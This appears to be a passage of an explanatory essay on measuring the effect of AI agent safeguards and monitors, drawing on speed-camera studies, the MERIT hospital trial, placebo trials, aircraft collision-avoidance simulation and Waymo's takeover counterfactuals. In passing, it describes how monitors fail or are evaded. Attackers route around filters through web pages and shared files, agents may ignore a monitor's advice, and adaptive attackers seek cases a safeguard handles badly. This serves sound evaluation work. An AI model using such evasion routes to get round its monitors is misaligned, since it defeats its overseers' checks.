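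Researchers still use empirical Bayes. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate mobile cameras. Other researchers have added untreated locations as controls. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* describes a study that used 4,787 random points on the road network for this purpose.

Engineers seldom need empirical Bayes for agents. Transport Scotland notes that the ideal baseline period would begin after the decision to install a camera, but such baselines are rarely available because nobody wants to delay the installation. With an agent, an engineer can create that baseline in an afternoon by rerunning the selected tasks without the safeguard. Empirical Bayes remains useful when reruns are impossible, such as when an operator gives a monitor to the customers who reported the most incidents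 last month. The average for similar customers then has to come from the same version of the agent.

Drivers can also avoid cameras by taking other roads, which moves collisions there. An earlier project put 21 speed cameras and 12 red-light cameras on 85 km of trunk roads in West London, with roads in the rest of London as the control. Over three years, the trunk roads had 226 fewer fatal or serious collisions than expected, but other roads in West London had about 75 more. So a third of the gain may have been lost, partly because some drivers changed routes. Attackers deliberately look for unguarded routes, so an agent safeguard could lose much more of its gain this way. If a filter checks only an agent's email, the evaluator should also count attacks that arrive through web pages and shared files.

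### Hospitals that improved without the new team

A medical emergency team comes to a hospital ward when a patient starts to deteriorate, ideally before the heart stops. Like an agent monitor, it works only if someone notices the problem and the response helps. Individual hospitals had reported better outcomes after introducing a team, but those studies compared each hospital only with its own past.

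In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Randomising whole hospitals avoids having staff learn to call for help early with one patient and then do the same for control patients. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months.

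| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | New emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Staff called for help almost three times as often in the hospitals with new teams as in the control hospitals, but the difference between the groups in the main outcome could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from their earlier levels in the two groups combined. Without the control hospitals, the investigators might have credited the new teams with the whole improvement.

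The trial doesn't rule out that the teams helped. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes* suggests that 23 hospitals may have been too few, and notes that staff referred only a minority of eligible patients. Staff had called the team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. If a team reached 30% of the patients who needed it and prevented 30% of the bad outcomes among them, bad outcomes would fall by 9% overall, about the difference the trial observed. The trial was too small to distinguish a team like that from one with no effect. The result apparently didn't persuade hospitals to give up their teams, since none of those assigned one had done so by 2006, according to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*.

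Meta's trial of its coding monitor had the same kind of dilution, and comparing only flagged sessions would have reduced it. Controls from the same period matter even more for agents than for hospitals, because a model can change overnight, while hospital care usually changes over months or years.

### How much patients improve without treatment

A trial with three arms can separate the improvement of treated patients into spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and the effect of the treatment itself. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 such trials covering 2,900 patients. Each trial randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment, which was usually psychological or physical rather than a drug. Because the trials used different scales, the researchers expressed every change in standard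 deviations.

| Arm | Average improvement (95% interval) | Increase over the row above, as a share of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 24% |
| Placebo | 0.44 (0.28 to 0.61) | 20% |
| Active treatment | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.16) | 56% |

On average, about a quarter of the improvement after treatment would have happened anyway. That quarter includes regression to the mean, since people tend to enter trials when their symptoms are worst. More than half of the improvement in the placebo arm would also have happened without the placebo. Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the *BMJ*'s website for the phrase "placebo effect" and found that 90% of the articles wrongly applied it to the whole change in the placebo arm. An evaluator would make the same mistake by attributing every recovery after a sham message to the message.

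The spontaneous share was 45% for nausea and 35% for depression, while untreated insomnia didn't improve at all. Some of these figures come from two or three trials, but they vary enough that subtracting a standard 24% from every treatment's result could be misleading. Agents' unaided recovery rates also vary widely, so each safeguard needs its own untreated comparison group.

Patients in these trials know when they are receiving no treatment, and disappointment may lead them to report worse symptoms. This matters less for agents, because an agent that receives no message has no sign that one was withheld. However, a human grader who can see which runs contain a message may still favour those runs.

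### Collisions left unresolved and collisions induced

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and directs pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely. Mid-air collisions are too rare for a useful comparison of aircraft with and without the system, so engineers rely on simulation. They generate many encounters from statistical models of recorded air traffic, then simulate each one twice, with and without the system. The outcome they usually count is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

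The main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it).

A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every near-collision, 1 means no net effect, and anything above 1 means net harm. Near-collisions with the system are either unresolved, because they would have happened anyway, or induced, because the system's instructions caused them. Using the earlier symbols, with *b* for cases that end badly either way, *r* for rescues and *d* for disruptions,

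risk ratio = *b*/(*b* + *r*) + *d*/(*b* + *r*).

The first term is the unresolved part and the second is the induced part. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system. The system resolves 180 of them and leaves 20, so the unresolved part is 20/200, or 0.10. In the other 9,800 encounters, it can only do harm. If it turns 1% of those into near-collisions, it induces 98, which an engineer who simulated only the 200 dangerous encounters would miss. The risk ratio would then rise to 0.59, so a system that resolves 90% of dangerous encounters would remove only 41% of the risk.

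Separating unresolved collisions from induced ones also helps engineers decide what to change. Earlier or stronger instructions may reduce unresolved collisions, while fewer instructions or better coordination between aircraft may reduce induced ones.

Simulation results depend heavily on how the simulated pilots respond. In 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance system had told the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but the airliner's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A simulation in which every pilot obeys the system would miss that kind of accident. A test of an agent monitor should likewise include agents that ignore its advice and users who give conflicting instructions.

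Branching a saved run is the closest equivalent for agents, and the risk ratio works there too. The split is less reliable if the agent samples its actions, because some chance differences will look like induced failures. Air traffic simulations can limit this problem by using the same random numbers for the pilots' behaviour in both versions of an encounter. Pilots also don't search for encounters in which the system gives bad advice, whereas an attacker may look for cases that a safeguard handles badly. A risk ratio based on last year's attacks could therefore be much too optimistic.

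### What would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tested its cars with trained operators who could take over at any moment. After each takeover, as after a safeguard stops an AI agent, it was unclear whether the system would have recovered on its own. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, tried to find out by simulating the next few seconds as if the operator had done nothing. Their data cover 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, and 65,000 miles without them.

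The simulation had four steps:

1. Restart the driving software from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, using the recorded sensor data.
2. Check whether the simulated car would ever occupy the same space as another road user, whose movements at this stage come from the recording.
3. If it would, replace the recorded movements with a model of how that person would have reacted to the car's new path.
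4. Check again for contact, and estimate how severe it would be.

Step 3 is necessary because other people react to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so without a model of that driver the simulation would show a rear-end collision.

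In Waymo's models, a driver, cyclist or pedestrian reacted to unexpected events after a delay and within human limits on braking and steering. Waymo calibrated the models on recorded collisions and near-collisions. Each model gave only one response to a given situation, although real people vary and are sometimes distracted. In one case, Schwall and colleagues assumed that a driver going the wrong way at night was too impaired or tired to react. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the wrong-way driver hit it at 29 miles per hour.

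| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Possible injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The cars actually had 20 contacts, but the table counts two of them as simulated because they would have been worse if the operator had not taken over. The operators therefore seem to have prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe. A safety record that counted only real contacts would have left out more than half of the 47 that the software might have had without the operators.

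Counting each takeover as a rescue would instead have exaggerated the operators' effect about a thousandfold. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers for the 27 contacts prevented. Most weren't emergencies, since Waymo counted every switch to manual driving.

Later research bears on how far to trust the simulated drivers. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that human response times are hard to measure in real traffic because there is often no clear moment to start timing. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reports that a reference model with a fixed reaction time braked later than real drivers did in near misses. Such a model would simulate collisions that real drivers would have avoided, and the operators would get credit for preventing them. Waymo's 2020 models already tied reactions to violated expectations, so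 they may not have had this fault. In newer models, reaction timing depends on how quickly evidence of a conflict builds up.

Driverless operation offers a rough check on the predicted total. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles without an operator, none with a reported injury. The 47 actual and simulated contacts in the earlier data amount to about 7.6 per million miles, so the driverless rate was 2.6 times as high. This isn't a clean test of the simulation, because the software had changed and Waymo had begun carrying passengers in California. But it doesn't support the idea that the simulation exaggerated the number of contacts.

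By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without an operator, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but they can't show whether any of the 29 simulated contacts would have happened.

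Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable. Waymo records even the slightest contact, but about 60% of human drivers' crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police, according to Favaro and colleagues. The same bias would arise if an evaluator counted failures from detailed logs in monitored agent runs but from user complaints in unmonitored ones.

When a human reviewer stops an agent, an engineer can use Waymo's method by letting a copy of the agent continue in a simulated environment. The engineer can run the continuation hundreds of times with a different simulated customer each time, whereas Waymo used a single response. But Waymo had to predict other people's behaviour for only a few seconds. An agent might have kept working for hours, so small errors in how simulated customers respond could add up. If the other party is an attacker, the simulation also has to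 represent someone who changes tactics when the first attempt fails.

For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues tested the software version that was driving at the time. Engineers had used those same events to improve the latest version, so testing it on them could have been misleading. Agent developers face the same problem when they train a new model on past incidents. The new model may handle all of those incidents without help, making the safeguard look unnecessary, but still need the safeguard for incidents that weren't in its training data.
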